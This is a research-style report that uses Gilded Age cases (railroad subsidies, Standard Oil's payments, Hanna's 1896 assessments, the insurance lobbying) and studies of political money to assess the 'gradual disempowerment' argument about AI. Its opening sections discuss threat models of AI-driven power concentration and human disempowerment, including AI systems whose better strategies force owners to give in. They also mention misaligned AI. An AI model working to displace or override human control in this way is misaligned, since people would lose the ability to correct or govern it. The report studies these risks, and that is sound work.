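# What past episodes of wealth converting into political power imply for AI disempowerment

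## The question, the claim about AI, and the American background

Rich people and large companies have often used money to gain a say in government. They pay for election campaigns, hire lobbyists and former officials, and buy newspapers, and rich people sometimes run for office themselves. In this report, "conversion" means using wealth to gain lasting influence over policy, public office or public opinion.

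Historians, economists and political scientists have long studied how wealth becomes political power, and artificial intelligence (AI) has given them a new reason to. If AI systems come to do most of the work that people now do for pay, the income from that work may go to a few firms and their owners. The question is how quickly that wealth could become influence over law, government and public opinion, and what could slow it. Nobody has yet seen this happen in full with AI, so most of the evidence comes from earlier fortunes, especially those of American industrialists in the late nineteenth century.

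Formal power, which economists call de jure power, comes from law, through a vote, a seat in a legislature or a judge's commission. Informal power, which they call de facto power, comes from money, organisation or force. A railroad company has no vote, but legislators may still hesitate to oppose the only company that carries their state's grain to market. Capture occurs when a public body serves the interests it exists to control, as when a railroad commission sets the rates that the railroads want. The argument about AI is mostly about leverage, which is the labour, votes, taxes or military service that people can withhold to force concessions.

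### The gradual disempowerment argument

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and co-authors published a paper arguing that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. They called this gradual disempowerment. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours sets out the argument as a chain of six claims in its summary, *Gradual disempowerment*.

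The argument starts from the observation that large systems such as economies and governments serve people fairly well. Despite exceptions such as wars and pollution, populations have grown, become richer and lived longer over the long run. Part of the reason is that people vote and firms must sell things people want. Kulveit and his co-authors add that these systems also serve people because they depend on human work and thinking. A state funded by taxes on wages, for example, does better when its citizens are healthy and educated, and worse when they strike or rebel.

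AI weakens that dependence. As firms and ministries hand work to machines, they have less reason to look after the people who used to do it. Competition speeds the handover. A bank whose AI trades better than human traders takes business from its rivals, so the rivals buy AI too. A politician with a good AI adviser wins, so the next candidate gets one. Early adopters feel no loss, because things are going well for them. All this can happen without anyone plotting it, even if the AI systems do exactly what their users ask.

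The trouble then spreads from one system to another. Firms that gain from AI can spend some of the extra money on shaping policy and opinion in their favour. Friendlier policy lets them use AI more widely, which brings them more money to spend in the same way. Eventually people lose influence permanently, and in the most extreme version humanity dies out.

The step from money to policy is the one that history can test most directly, but the paper covers it quickly. Kulveit and his co-authors support it with brief examples, such as the tobacco industry, and don't estimate how long the owner of a new fortune takes to win a favourable law or how much they must spend. Douglas later included studies of historical parallels in a published list of research projects that he hoped other people would take up.

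The missing rate matters because the sentence "wealth buys influence, which brings more wealth" fits cases that lead to very different futures. Suppose a firm spends a million dollars on politics and wins a rule worth two million a year. It can spend more next time, and the loop grows. If the same million instead wins a rule worth half a million, and a rival's lobbyists get the rule repealed two years later, the loop stalls.

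Other writers have described the mechanism in more detail but have not given the rate. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that anyone who wants to do something on a very large scale must persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. An AI workforce would not need to be persuaded, so employees would lose a kind of leverage that seldom appears in accounts of lobbying and donations.

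Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes one route in more detail. Governments want growth and fear foreign rivals, so they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The exemptions help those companies absorb firms in energy, logistics and other industries. Because AI matters to national security, the companies then become partners of the state. Eventually they can refuse service to a disfavoured firm or a whole country, and the leverage that workers once had through national strikes would belong to the companies' owners. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. He adds that the route depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading AI models, and that it would fail if they could do so cheaply.

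*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a temporary lead could become permanent. A company or country at the frontier could file patents on an unprecedented scale or use its brief influence to write regulations that protect its position.

Companies may gain political influence without spending money. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025), a law professor in Singapore, argues that AI is already moving economic and, increasingly, political power from governments to companies. He writes that states outside the European Union have been slow to pass new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation abroad. A researcher who counted only donations would miss this kind of influence. Chesterman compares the technology giants with the East India Company, the British trading firm that in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global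 trade and had its own army. He grants that today's companies lack that measure of economic or military power, but he thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

### Power for a few people, or for none

The argument can lead to two different conclusions. One is power concentration, in which a few people make nearly all the important decisions. The other is full disempowerment, in which people lose power altogether, and even the richest owner or the head of a government cannot change the course of events.

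*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, makes a strong case for distinguishing inequality among people from losses to humanity as a whole. If AI does all the work, people earn no wages, but all the income still goes to human owners as long as AI systems own no property. Even if AI systems did earn wages, developers could copy them so easily that competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. This would likely create enormous inequality among people, but it would not by itself take wealth away from people as a whole.

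The same notes apply this reasoning to the state. A few dozen people lead the most powerful governments and AI companies. If developers had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, these leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to strike a deal to prevent it. The author therefore finds gradual disempowerment convincing only in versions that end in power concentration or rely on misaligned AI. After a couple of days' reading, the author guesses that full disempowerment with alignment solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

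One reply is that owning something is different from controlling it. In a scenario that 80,000 Hours sketches, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems, the share price collapses because the systems had the better strategy, and the board gives in. The owners still collect the income but no longer decide what the company does. No one has measured whether competition would put that much pressure on the people at the top.

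History is direct evidence about power concentration, because in every past case people used wealth to gain power over other people. It is only indirect evidence about full disempowerment, because no past society had anything except people for power to pass to. The record can still help with one part of that question, which is how rulers treat a population whose work or taxes they do not need. The usual example is rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxing their citizens. But finding that railroad owners took ten years, or forty, to win over a legislature would barely change the estimated chance of AI systems displacing their owners.

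Concentration need not be permanent either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts lasting disempowerment from concentrated power must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment partly by noting that people will keep the formal power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow process leaves time to study the problem and respond, perhaps with help from AI.

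80,000 Hours is less reassured by elections. If AI brings very fast change, elections held every few years may come too late to affect much, and lobbying and misinformation could distort them anyway. The dispute is therefore about lag, the number of years between two dated steps. Voters who keep their formal power can undo a conversion of wealth into political power if they act before it becomes entrenched. The American case is useful because most white men could vote throughout the period, so it is possible to look up how long they and their representatives took to use their formal power to correct such conversions.

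### The Gilded Age and the Progressive Era

The Gilded Age lasted from about 1870 to 1900. Farish notes in *The rise of industrialization and reform* that its name comes from an 1873 satirical novel by Mark Twain about greed and corruption. In the decades after the Civil War of 1861–65, oil refining, steel and electrical power became large industries, and railroads connected remote regions to a national market. Many farmers had only one railroad within reach. According to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, railroads gave large shippers rebates that farmers with small loads could not get.

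Companies in some industries combined into trusts. The National Archives' *Sherman Anti-Trust Act (1890)* explains that in a trust, shareholders of several companies transferred their shares to one group of trustees and received certificates entitling them to part of the joint profits. The Standard Oil Trust of 1882 put nine trustees in charge of all its companies.

Opposition had begun by the 1870s, when farmers in the Granger movement, which started as a support network for isolated rural communities, won control of several state legislatures and passed laws against the railroads. National reform accelerated in the Progressive Era, from about 1900 to 1917. Some people at the time feared an outcome much like the one AI researchers now discuss. Jack London's 1908 novel *The Iron Heel*, which The American Yawp's *The Progressive Era* quotes at its opening, depicts a corporate oligarchy ruling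 the United States.

The main reforms were these:

- 1883: the Pendleton Act introduced competitive examinations for some federal jobs.
- 1887: the Interstate Commerce Act required reasonable railroad rates, prohibited special rebates and created a five-member commission.
- 1888: Massachusetts became the first state to adopt the secret ballot.
- 1890: the Sherman Act outlawed trusts and other combinations in restraint of trade.
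- 1907: the Tillman Act barred corporations from giving money to federal election campaigns.
- 1913: the Sixteenth Amendment allowed a federal income tax, and the Seventeenth gave voters, instead of state legislatures, the choice of senators.
- 1914: Congress passed the Clayton Act, a second antitrust law, and created the Federal Trade Commission.

### Three dates, and a test for countermeasures

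Each episode of conversion needs three dates, because a list of laws does not show how fast conversion happened. These are the year the fortune arose, the year its owners first won a documented policy favour, and the year of the first effective countermeasure. A countermeasure is any law, institution or practice meant to stop or slow conversion. The first two dates show how fast money became influence, and the last two show how long the owners had that influence before an effective countermeasure.

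The date a fortune began is partly a matter of judgement, since companies grow over years. The first documented favour may not have been the first, since earlier ones may have gone unrecorded or their records may have been lost. Sometimes the favour comes first, because a government grant created the fortune. Historians also write more about rich men who gained power than about those who tried and failed, so an average over famous cases will probably make conversion look faster and more certain than it was.

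The countermeasure date is the hardest to determine, because a law's passage is easy to date and its effect is not. The Sherman Act passed the Senate by 51 votes to 1 and the House by 242 to 0, which could mean either that the public had overwhelmed the trusts or that the trusts saw little in the bill to fear.

So the same three questions apply to every countermeasure: did an outcome change, compared with what, and for how long? A ban on company donations, for example, may reduce the donations that companies report, but the outcome of interest is whether officials make different decisions. A fall in decisions favourable to companies is weak evidence that the ban worked if they fell just as much in neighbouring states without one. If companies find another way to influence officials within two elections, the ban delayed the conversion of wealth into power by about that long, which is still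 worth knowing. The relevant year is the one in which the outcome changed, even if the law passed much earlier.

Carvalho doubts that earlier waves of automation are the best guide to AI. Industrial machines automated certain kinds of manual work, whereas AI automates thinking and applies to a very wide range of tasks. Companies can also sell it worldwide from one place, and it matters to national security even in peacetime. He finds the devastation of indigenous societies under colonial rule a more instructive precedent. Chesterman, by contrast, suggests that looking back at earlier technologies may be more useful than forecasting.

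Carvalho's differences could shorten the first gap more than the second. An AI company selling worldwide could get rich much faster than an oil refiner did in the 1870s, and security fears could bring it favours sooner. AI companies already spend money on American elections. Nothing on his list would obviously help Congress pass bills or courts decide cases faster. 80,000 Hours does mention AI tools that might help on that side, such as ones that gather citizens' preferences for more direct democracy or make government more transparent. Without such tools, the first gap could shrink to a year or two while the second stays as long as it was for the railroads.

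## How Gilded Age fortunes gained political influence, and how long it took

### Railroads, where the favour came first

Railroads made some of the largest fortunes of the 1860s and 1870s, and in the best-known case government aid came before the fortunes. In July 1862 Congress passed the Pacific Railway Act, which chartered the Union Pacific to build west from the Missouri River. The act offered the same aid to the Union Pacific and the Central Pacific, a company led by four Sacramento merchants. For each mile of track, the government lent between $16,000 and $48,000 in bonds, depending on the terrain, and gave ten square miles of public land. Two years later Congress doubled the land and let the companies borrow from private lenders who would be repaid before the government if a railroad failed. The merchants were prosperous, but they could not have paid for a line across the Sierra Nevada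 themselves.

Congress had its own reasons to support the railroad. It was fighting the Civil War and wanted to tie California to the Union, and the Act was meant, according to its title, to give the government use of the line for military purposes. Carvalho's route for AI companies starts similarly, with a state that helps private firms because it thinks it needs them. The merchants also had help from Leland Stanford, who was governor of California in 1862 and 1863 while he was president of the Central Pacific, and who signed laws that gave his own company public aid.

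Once railroad men grew rich, they used their money to protect their wealth. The men who controlled the Union Pacific also owned a construction company, Crédit Mobilier, and had the railroad hire it at inflated prices. The railroad went into debt while the construction company paid its owners large dividends. In the winter of 1867–68 Oakes Ames, a Massachusetts congressman and one of those owners, sold shares to other members of Congress at well below their market value. He wrote to an associate that he was placing them where they would do the most good. The *New York Sun* published the story in September 1872, and the House censured Ames and one other member the following February. Investigators concluded that Ames had meant to buy influence, but they could not tie the shares to particular votes. He seems mainly to have wanted Congress to leave the company alone, and it is hard to show that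 the shares kept anyone from introducing a bill.

*Railroaded* (2011) by Richard White, as Blevins summarises it, argues that the transcontinental railroads were business and political failures that should not have been built when and where they were. Stanford University's description of the book links new forms of corruption to the railroads' dependence on public money. An interviewer for *Governing* put White's thesis more bluntly, saying that the companies survived only by corruptly securing that money. If White is right, the railroads lobbied at least as much from weakness as from strength, because a company that will go bankrupt without a subsidy has to keep lobbyists in Washington, while a profitable one can do without the subsidy.

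Railroads gained most of their influence through cheaper, more routine means than Crédit Mobilier. They gave legislators, judges and newspaper editors free travel passes, which cost the companies almost nothing and which they could decline to renew. They also kept local lawyers on retainer, paying them a regular fee to be available. Many legislators were practising lawyers, so a railroad could legally pay a politician without asking for anything in particular.

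Sometimes a railroad owner could change the law through the courts alone. In 1884 the financier Jay Gould got a federal court to put his Wabash railroad into receivership before it had missed a payment. In receivership, a court-appointed manager runs a company and holds off its creditors. *Constituting Corporations and Markets* (Berk, 1990) describes how some bondholders objected and won a separate receiver for the eastern part of the line. The courts and bondholders soon gave way, and Gould had changed receivership law to suit large national railroads without a vote in any legislature.

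### The Southern Pacific in California

In 1868 the Central Pacific's owners took over the Southern Pacific, which became the most powerful business in California. One of its methods, which didn't require bribing legislators, was to threaten to invest elsewhere. In 1872 Los Angeles feared that the new line through southern California would bypass it, so county voters approved a subsidy of about $600,000, which included the public's shares in the local railroad to the harbour. The trains arrived in 1876. San Bernardino refused to pay, so the company put its station a few miles away in a new town.

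Californians tried to control the Southern Pacific in 1879 by adopting a new constitution with an elected three-member commission to set railroad rates. In a clear case of regulatory capture, the company soon had allies on the commission, which did little to restrain it for the next three decades. Hiram Johnson won the governorship in 1910 by promising to drive the company out of state politics, and in 1911 the legislature gave the commission real power over rates.

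But the company lost some large fights in the meantime. In 1897 the House voted down a bill that would have given the Central Pacific decades more to repay its federal loans. That year a federal board also chose San Pedro for Los Angeles's deep-water harbour over the company's preferred site at Santa Monica. Los Angeles merchants had campaigned for San Pedro because they did not want one railroad to control the port.

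### Standard Oil, where the money came first

Standard Oil's owners became rich through a private bargain and needed little from politicians at the start. The company's share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4% to 90% during the 1870s, according to Lamoreaux's *The Problem of Bigness* (2019). In 1872 several railroads planned to divide the oil traffic among themselves and have a chosen group of refiners hold them to their shares. Those refiners would receive rebates on their own oil and payments on the oil their competitors shipped. Violent opposition from oil producers ended the plan within months. But while it still looked likely to go ahead, Standard's president, John D. Rockefeller, persuaded the other Cleveland refiners to sell to him at prices many of them thought too low. Standard was then big enough to demand rebates on its own, and it used them to buy most of the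 remaining independents.

The price of lamp oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 over the decade, so buyers had little reason to complain. Critics worried about how the company treated competitors and about its money in politics. The evidence about its political money is uneven, but it is better for later years.

The earliest alleged case dates from 1876. In *The Standard Oil Company and Politics*, the journalist Ida Tarbell (1904) had no doubt that two politicians with ties to Standard stopped a congressional inquiry and the first bill to regulate interstate commerce. They were Henry Payne of Ohio, whose son became Standard's treasurer, and Johnson Camden of West Virginia, who ran an allied oil company. If she was right, Standard gained a policy favour only four years after the Cleveland purchases. But Tarbell, whose father was an independent oil man, conceded that the evidence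 for the examples from these years was poor, and Camden did not enter Congress until 1881. No one proved the later charge that Standard bought Payne his Senate seat in 1884. Payne voted against the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but it passed.

In 1887 Pennsylvania's oil producers backed a bill to cap what Standard Oil's pipelines could charge for moving and storing oil. The company sent its best lawyer and a senior pipeline manager to the state capital, argued its case in newspapers it subsidised, and hired a young legislator to organise the opposition. The bill lost by 25 votes to 18. A senator on the producers' side later claimed that the leader of Standard's forces had received $65,000, which Tarbell could neither confirm nor rule out. She also thought the bill deserved to lose. Most of its prices were below the cost of the service, and even the producers' lawyer kept apologising for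 it, so Standard might have won on its own lawyer's arguments alone.

A threat to an official's career worked less well. In 1890 Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued to dissolve Standard's Ohio company because state law did not allow it to join the trust. Mark Hanna, a Cleveland businessman and Republican organiser, wrote to Watson that he was in line for promotion in the party and that the lawsuit was "a great mistake". A later attorney general said that Watson had also turned down repeated bribes, though Lamoreaux finds that hard to substantiate. Watson continued the suit and won in 1892. Standard then dissolved the trust but kept its monopoly by reorganising in New Jersey, which had just changed its law to let one company own others.

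The best evidence of payments is in letters that John Archbold, who by then ran Standard Oil day to day, sent to Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio in 1900. American Heritage's *Hearst's Little Time Bomb* (2026) prints several. In February, Archbold complained of an "objectionable" bill and hoped it could be killed without difficulty. He sent Foraker $15,000 on 26 March and another $15,000 on 17 April, when he also said he was pleased with how things had turned out.

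Two of the bills Archbold disliked, both before the Ohio legislature, would have made corporations list their shareholders. According to the Sunday Oregonian's *Foraker Tells About Big Draft* (1908), one died on the calendar. The sponsor of the other reported back a version without the shareholder list on 11 April, six days before the second payment, and the state senate never acted on it.

Foraker replied that Standard had hired him as a lawyer to advise on its reorganisation in Ohio, and that the work had nothing to do with Congress. This did not resolve the question of the two bills in the Ohio legislature. In his favour, he produced a letter showing that he had returned a further $50,000, which he said was for an attempt to buy a newspaper, and he had backed a candidate whom Archbold opposed. A retainer could pay for legal advice, for help defeating a bill, or for both, and perhaps even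 Foraker and Archbold did not clearly separate the two.

By 1904 Standard Oil was giving money to President Theodore Roosevelt's Republican Party, but it gained little in return. Senator Boies Penrose of Pennsylvania later admitted that he had received $25,000 from Archbold, and said that another $100,000 had gone to the Republican National Committee. *The Commoner*, a Democratic weekly, printed his speech as *Secrets of the Republican Campaign Fund Leak* (1912). The Timaru Herald's *America* (1908) reports a Democratic charge that Standard's men paid on the understanding that Roosevelt's administration would treat the company less harshly, and that they refused when the party asked for more. Roosevelt denied any knowledge of such requests in his *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Moses E. Clapp*. The government sued Standard in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911.

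### Mark Hanna's assessments in 1896

Hanna had more success as a fundraiser. He ran William McKinley's 1896 presidential campaign against the Democrat William Jennings Bryan, who wanted the government to coin silver freely as well as gold. That would have raised prices and let indebted farmers repay their loans in dollars that were worth less, at the lenders' expense.

Even with so much at stake, Wall Street did not contribute immediately. Croly (1912) writes in his admiring biography, *Marcus Alonzo Hanna, His Life and Work*, that Hanna met the railroad president James J. Hill by chance in New York on 15 August. Hanna was so discouraged by the financiers' refusal to contribute that he talked about quitting. Hill spent the next five days taking him around Wall Street, and the campaign was never short of cash again. McKinley won the election 80 days after Hanna and Hill met.

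Hanna's innovation was to charge companies a set rate instead of begging for donations. Overby (2003) describes the rate as a percentage of company profits, but for banks it was a quarter of one per cent of their capital and surplus. A circular that three Pittsburgh bankers sent out on 2 September survives in The Commoner's *How The Banks Filled Hanna's War Chest In 1896* (1906). After about a day of collecting, the bankers had listed two gifts of $5,000 and one of $2,750 from T. Mellon & Sons, and they told the small City Deposit Bank that its share would be about $450. A bank finds it harder to plead poverty when it sees its neighbours' names and a formula for its own share. One Pittsburgh bank did stay out, because a director hired a lawyer and prepared to seek an injunction. The reporter who obtained the circular offered it to a local paper that supposedly supported Bryan, but the paper's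 president decided not to "rock the boat".

Estimates of the total differ by a factor of more than three:

- Just under $3.5 million, from the audited accounts of the Republican National Committee, as Croly reports them. HarpWeek's *The Republican Campaign* also gives $3.5 million.
- $6 million or $7 million, which Croly calls a favourite estimate of the time and rejects.
- $12 million, which he attributes to sensational newspapers and irresponsible politicians.

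James Breen, the reporter with the circular, calculated that banks alone gave more than $2 million on the first of two calls, but he did not give a grand total. He assumed that banks holding about four-fifths of national bank capital paid the full rate. For Pittsburgh, he took the average gift of eight banks, most of which gave far more than City Deposit, and applied it to all seventy banks in the city. Bryan's own paper, *The Commoner*, reprinted his report.

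The audited figure is the best of these, but it is probably a minimum because it covers only money that went through the national committee. It would leave out gifts made directly to state parties and the free or discounted railroad tickets that, according to HarpWeek, helped bring some 750,000 people to hear McKinley speak from his front porch. Even this minimum is large compared with the roughly $1.5 million the party raised in 1892 and with Bryan's fund, which Macmillan's *Political Realignment in the Election of 1896* puts at about $1 million. Standard Oil alone gave Hanna $250,000, about a quarter of Bryan's total.

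The national committee spent the money mostly on persuasion and organisation. It paid 1,400 speakers, shipped more than 100 million pamphlets and leaflets from Chicago, and gave state committees about $900,000 to canvass and get out the vote. Croly believes that McKinley might have lost without this effort. His best evidence is from Iowa. A canvass there in early September pointed to a Bryan majority, but another in October, after six weeks of speakers and pamphlets, showed McKinley safely ahead. However, there was no similar state without the pamphlets to compare Iowa with, and wheat prices rose that autumn, which made farmers less desperate for cheap money.

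The donors mainly avoided a change in policy. The country was already on gold in practice, and Bryan's defeat kept it there. Congress confirmed this with the Gold Standard Act of 1900. McKinley also signed a higher tariff in 1897, which pleased manufacturers. Hanna entered the Senate that year when Ohio's governor appointed him to a vacant seat.

### The insurance companies and their lobbyist

Alton Parker, the Democratic candidate in 1904, said before the election that corporations were paying for Roosevelt's campaign. He could not prove it, but proof came the next September, when George Perkins, a vice-president of New York Life, testified to a New York legislative committee investigating life insurance. He said the company had given to the Republican National Committee in 1904 and in the two previous presidential campaigns. *Show new york life contributed thousands to re campaign funds*,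 a newspaper report of his testimony, adds that the 1904 cheque was made out to the bank J. P. Morgan and Company. The gift was about $50,000, according to a *New York Times* article that stevenwarran (2011) reprints. *Insurance Scandals* puts the total from three insurers at some £30,000, or nearly $150,000.

Perkins explained that the company had feared for its assets if the Democrats won. This makes sense for 1896, when a bondholding insurer had much to lose from cheaper dollars, but less so for 1904, because their candidate, Parker, had publicly endorsed the gold standard. By then giving may have become a habit.

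New York Life's managers made their political donations with the savings of people of modest means, many of whom presumably voted for Bryan or Parker. The average policy in 1904 was for only $2,076, as Louis Brandeis, the lawyer and later Supreme Court justice, pointed out in *Life Insurance*. In 1907 New York's highest court ruled by four votes to three that Perkins had no criminal intent and so had not committed larceny, the Taranaki Daily News reported in *American Justice* (1907).

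At the state level, politicians demanded money from insurers, and insurers also sought to influence politicians. New York politicians introduced insurance bills every year and withdrew them once the companies had paid, according to *Insurance Scandals*, which calls the payments blackmail. Mutual Life had kept a house in Albany since 1896 for entertaining legislators, according to EBSCO's *Armstrong Committee Examines the Insurance Industry*. New York Life's lobbyist, Andrew Hamilton, said that he had received $720,000 between 1899 and 1905 and that the tax bills he defeated had saved the company more than $2.5 million. If both figures are right, and all the money came from New York Life, the company saved about $3.50 for each dollar it spent. Hamilton was defending himself against a demand to repay $235,000, so he had reason to make his work look valuable. But his is one of the few accounts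 in which a participant gave figures for both the spending and the savings. On those figures, lobbying saved enough to fund more lobbying, and this cycle could keep growing until someone examined the companies' books.

### The lags

| Case | Fortune | First documented favour | First effective countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific and Central Pacific | Late 1860s | 1862 | 1871, the end of new federal land grants to railroads |
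| Southern Pacific in California | About 1870 | 1872 | 1911 |
| Standard Oil | 1872–79 | 1876 on weak evidence, 1900 on much better evidence | 1911 |
| Donors to McKinley | Before 1896 | 1900, or 1896 if Bryan's defeat counts | Uncertain |

In the two Pacific cases, favours came before the fortune or within a few years of it. The countermeasures took between nine and thirty-nine years. The nine-year countermeasure was only partial, because Congress stopped giving land away in 1871 but let the railroads keep most of the land they already had.

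How long Standard Oil took to turn its wealth into political influence depends on the standard of proof. Tarbell's account puts the first favour in 1876, four years after the Cleveland purchases and thirty-five years before the break-up. If proof requires a known payment and a bill that failed, the first favour came in 1900. By that standard, the company was a near-monopoly for about twenty years without a proven favour, and the break-up followed only eleven years after the first one. Both readings are defensible, and the true date of the first favour is probably somewhere between the two.

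The row for McKinley's donors has no firm final date because it is unclear whether the 1907 ban on corporate gifts had much effect. Smythe (2011), in *The Rise of the Corporation, the Birth of Public Relations*, doubts that it did and argues that large companies moved on to improving their public image.

Secrecy accounts for much of the delay. Ames's share sales stayed out of the newspapers for more than four years, Archbold's payments to Foraker for eight, and New York Life's first presidential gift for nine. Congress passed the 1907 ban sixteen months after Perkins testified. Exposure did not always bring a law so quickly, and Crédit Mobilier ended with two censures and no convictions. But voters could not object to a gift they had not heard about, so requiring companies to publish their payments might have shortened the delay by several years, even if it had not stopped any payments.

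### How much did the money change?

The sociologist Richard Hamilton rejects the claim that Hanna took control of the government for Wall Street in 1896. He examined McKinley's choices of cabinet members and ambassadors and found that McKinley acted independently of his business sponsors. Hamilton also objects to treating "big business" as a single actor with a single goal.

The appointments are good evidence against the claim that donors controlled McKinley, but weaker evidence against the claim that they got what they paid for. McKinley was a protectionist long before Hanna raised money from Wall Street, and he was already campaigning for the gold standard by the time the bankers paid. His winning was enough for the donors, even if they had no say in his choice of ambassadors. Money that helps a sympathetic candidate win can change policy a great deal without changing the candidate's views,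 and a study of appointments would not detect that effect. How much the money changed policy in 1896 depends on whether Bryan would otherwise have won, and we cannot tell that from the Iowa canvasses.

Hamilton's other objection has plenty of support in the cases above. Pennsylvania's oil producers were businessmen too, and they fought Standard for years. In the 1870s Collis Huntington of the Central Pacific and Thomas Scott of the Texas and Pacific lobbied Congress against each other over a southern route to the coast, and Scott never got the federal aid he wanted. Silver-mine owners gave to Bryan while bankers gave to McKinley. Rival interests like these often cancel out, so total spending on politics can be a poor guide to how much it changes policy. They cancel least when nearly all rich people want the same thing, as they did over the currency in 1896, or when the other side is too scattered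 to organise, as in Ohio, where no lobby pushed for publishing lists of shareholders.

Attempts to gain influence also failed outright in a fair number of these cases. Watson ignored Hanna's letters, and Roosevelt's government prosecuted a company that had helped pay for his election. George Cortelyou, who chaired the Republican National Committee in 1904, testified that he had refused money from the tobacco trust, according to the Morning Oregonian's *Cortelyou Says Cash Was Refused* (1912). The Searchlight's *And Foraker Says a Few* (1908) reported that even Foraker turned down a new retainer from Standard in May 1906.

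These case histories don't show how often attempts to buy influence succeeded. They can establish that Archbold paid Foraker by certificate of deposit, and on what days, but the surviving evidence is a very unrepresentative sample. Archbold's letters became public because his office boy wanted to sell them. American Heritage recounts that editors working for the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst gave the office boy a list of 200 people whose correspondence might interest them, and photographed the letters that looked promising. The editors wanted scandal, so they would have had no use for a letter to a politician who had politely declined.

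## Statistical studies of what political money buys

Politicians who take a donor's money and then ignore him rarely leave historians a record of it. Economists and political scientists try to count these cases as well as those in which the donor got what he wanted. They take every member of Congress, or every large company, and check whether more political money was associated with different results. Most of the studies below cover the United States since the 1970s, when disclosure laws made donations much easier to count.

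### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns cost about $200 million that year. At an ordinary rate of return, that would have bought donors favours worth perhaps $250 million to $300 million. Government spending and regulation involved hundreds of billions, so if policy was for sale, it was very cheap.

It still looked cheap a generation later. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, compared what several industries gave in 2000 with what they received from the government at around that time:

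| Industry | Political gifts, 2000 | Government money |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in subsidies to the energy industry |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports |
| Dairy producers | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion in price supports |

Companies gave less than one would expect if gifts produced even a tenth of this money. Forty percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had no political action committee (PAC), the fund through which a company's managers can give to candidates. Corporate PACs that gave averaged about $1,400 per legislator, when the law allowed $10,000 over two years.

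Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most political giving is a kind of consumption, like giving to charity. About 21 million Americans gave in 2000, an average of roughly $115 each, which is too little for anyone to expect a tax break in return. People give because they care about the result or because a friend asked them to. Giving of this kind should grow with income, and in elections for governor from 1976 to 2000, campaign spending rose about in step with personal income. The size of the state's budget made no further difference, whereas donors bidding for government money would presumably have given more as budgets grew. Small donors also reduce companies' leverage, because a candidate who can raise money from thousands of people does not depend on any one company.

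This account probably fits the late twentieth century better than the Gilded Age. Presidential campaigns in the 1880s and 1890s cost about three times as much, relative to national income, as the typical campaign since.

The same paper reviews nearly 40 studies of whether PAC gifts changed votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, the gifts had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against what the donors wanted. These tests are hard to do well because groups tend to give to legislators who already agree with them. A legislator who takes money from business and votes with business might have voted that way without the money.

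Ansolabehere and his co-authors used scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that rates House members from 0 to 100 by how often they vote for its positions. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score at most 2 points higher, while a change in the party holding the seat was associated with a difference of more than 30 points. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

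### Three replies to the puzzle

One reply is that a donor may not need to spend the money. A legislator who fears that a rich man will pay for her opponent's campaign has a reason to please him now, and no gift will appear in the records. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) compares researchers who count only actual gifts to a police force that thinks guns hardly matter in robberies because robbers seldom fire them. Such fear could explain why so little money changes hands. The explanation is hard to test, since a donor who gives nothing may be very powerful or not powerful at all.

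Politicians can also threaten companies, as when New York politicians introduced insurance bills so that companies would pay them to withdraw the bills. Companies could pay large sums this way and get no change in policy.

The second reply is that Tullock should have looked at lobbying rather than campaign contributions. Interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997 and 1998 combined, ten times what they gave through PACs. Counting lobbying reduces the puzzle but doesn't remove it, because $1.5 billion a year is still tiny compared with a federal budget of about $2 trillion.

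The third is that money works best where few people are watching. Recorded votes in Congress are public, and party leaders and voters care about many of them. A clause that helps one or two companies may never get a vote of its own. The sugar industry is the usual example of a narrow interest that did well. Ansolabehere and his co-authors cite an estimate by the economist Thomas Stratmann that a $3,000 gift from sugar producers made a vote for their subsidy almost certain. He calculated that the industry, which won a 1985 House vote by 267 to 146, would have lost it by 203 to 210 without the gifts. The gifts came to about $192,000, and the subsidy was later worth about $1.1 billion a year. If Stratmann is right, some policies were very cheap to buy, and it is unclear why more industries didn't do what sugar did.

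### What investors think political money is worth

Studies of votes miss favours that never come to a vote. Share prices might reflect these favours, because investors care about a company's profits whatever their source. An event study measures how far a share price moves when news arrives, after allowing for that day's movement in the rest of the market.

Suppose a company is worth $50 billion and its shares usually rise and fall by the same percentage as the market. A court unexpectedly upholds a ban on corporate gifts. The market rises 0.5% that day and the company's shares fall 0.5%. The shares did 1 percentage point worse than usual, so investors seem to think the ruling will cost the company about $500 million. If they had given the ban a 50% chance of surviving, half of the loss was already in the price, and the ban's full cost is about $1 billion. Shares also move for unrelated reasons,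 so researchers average over many companies and compare donors with non-donors.

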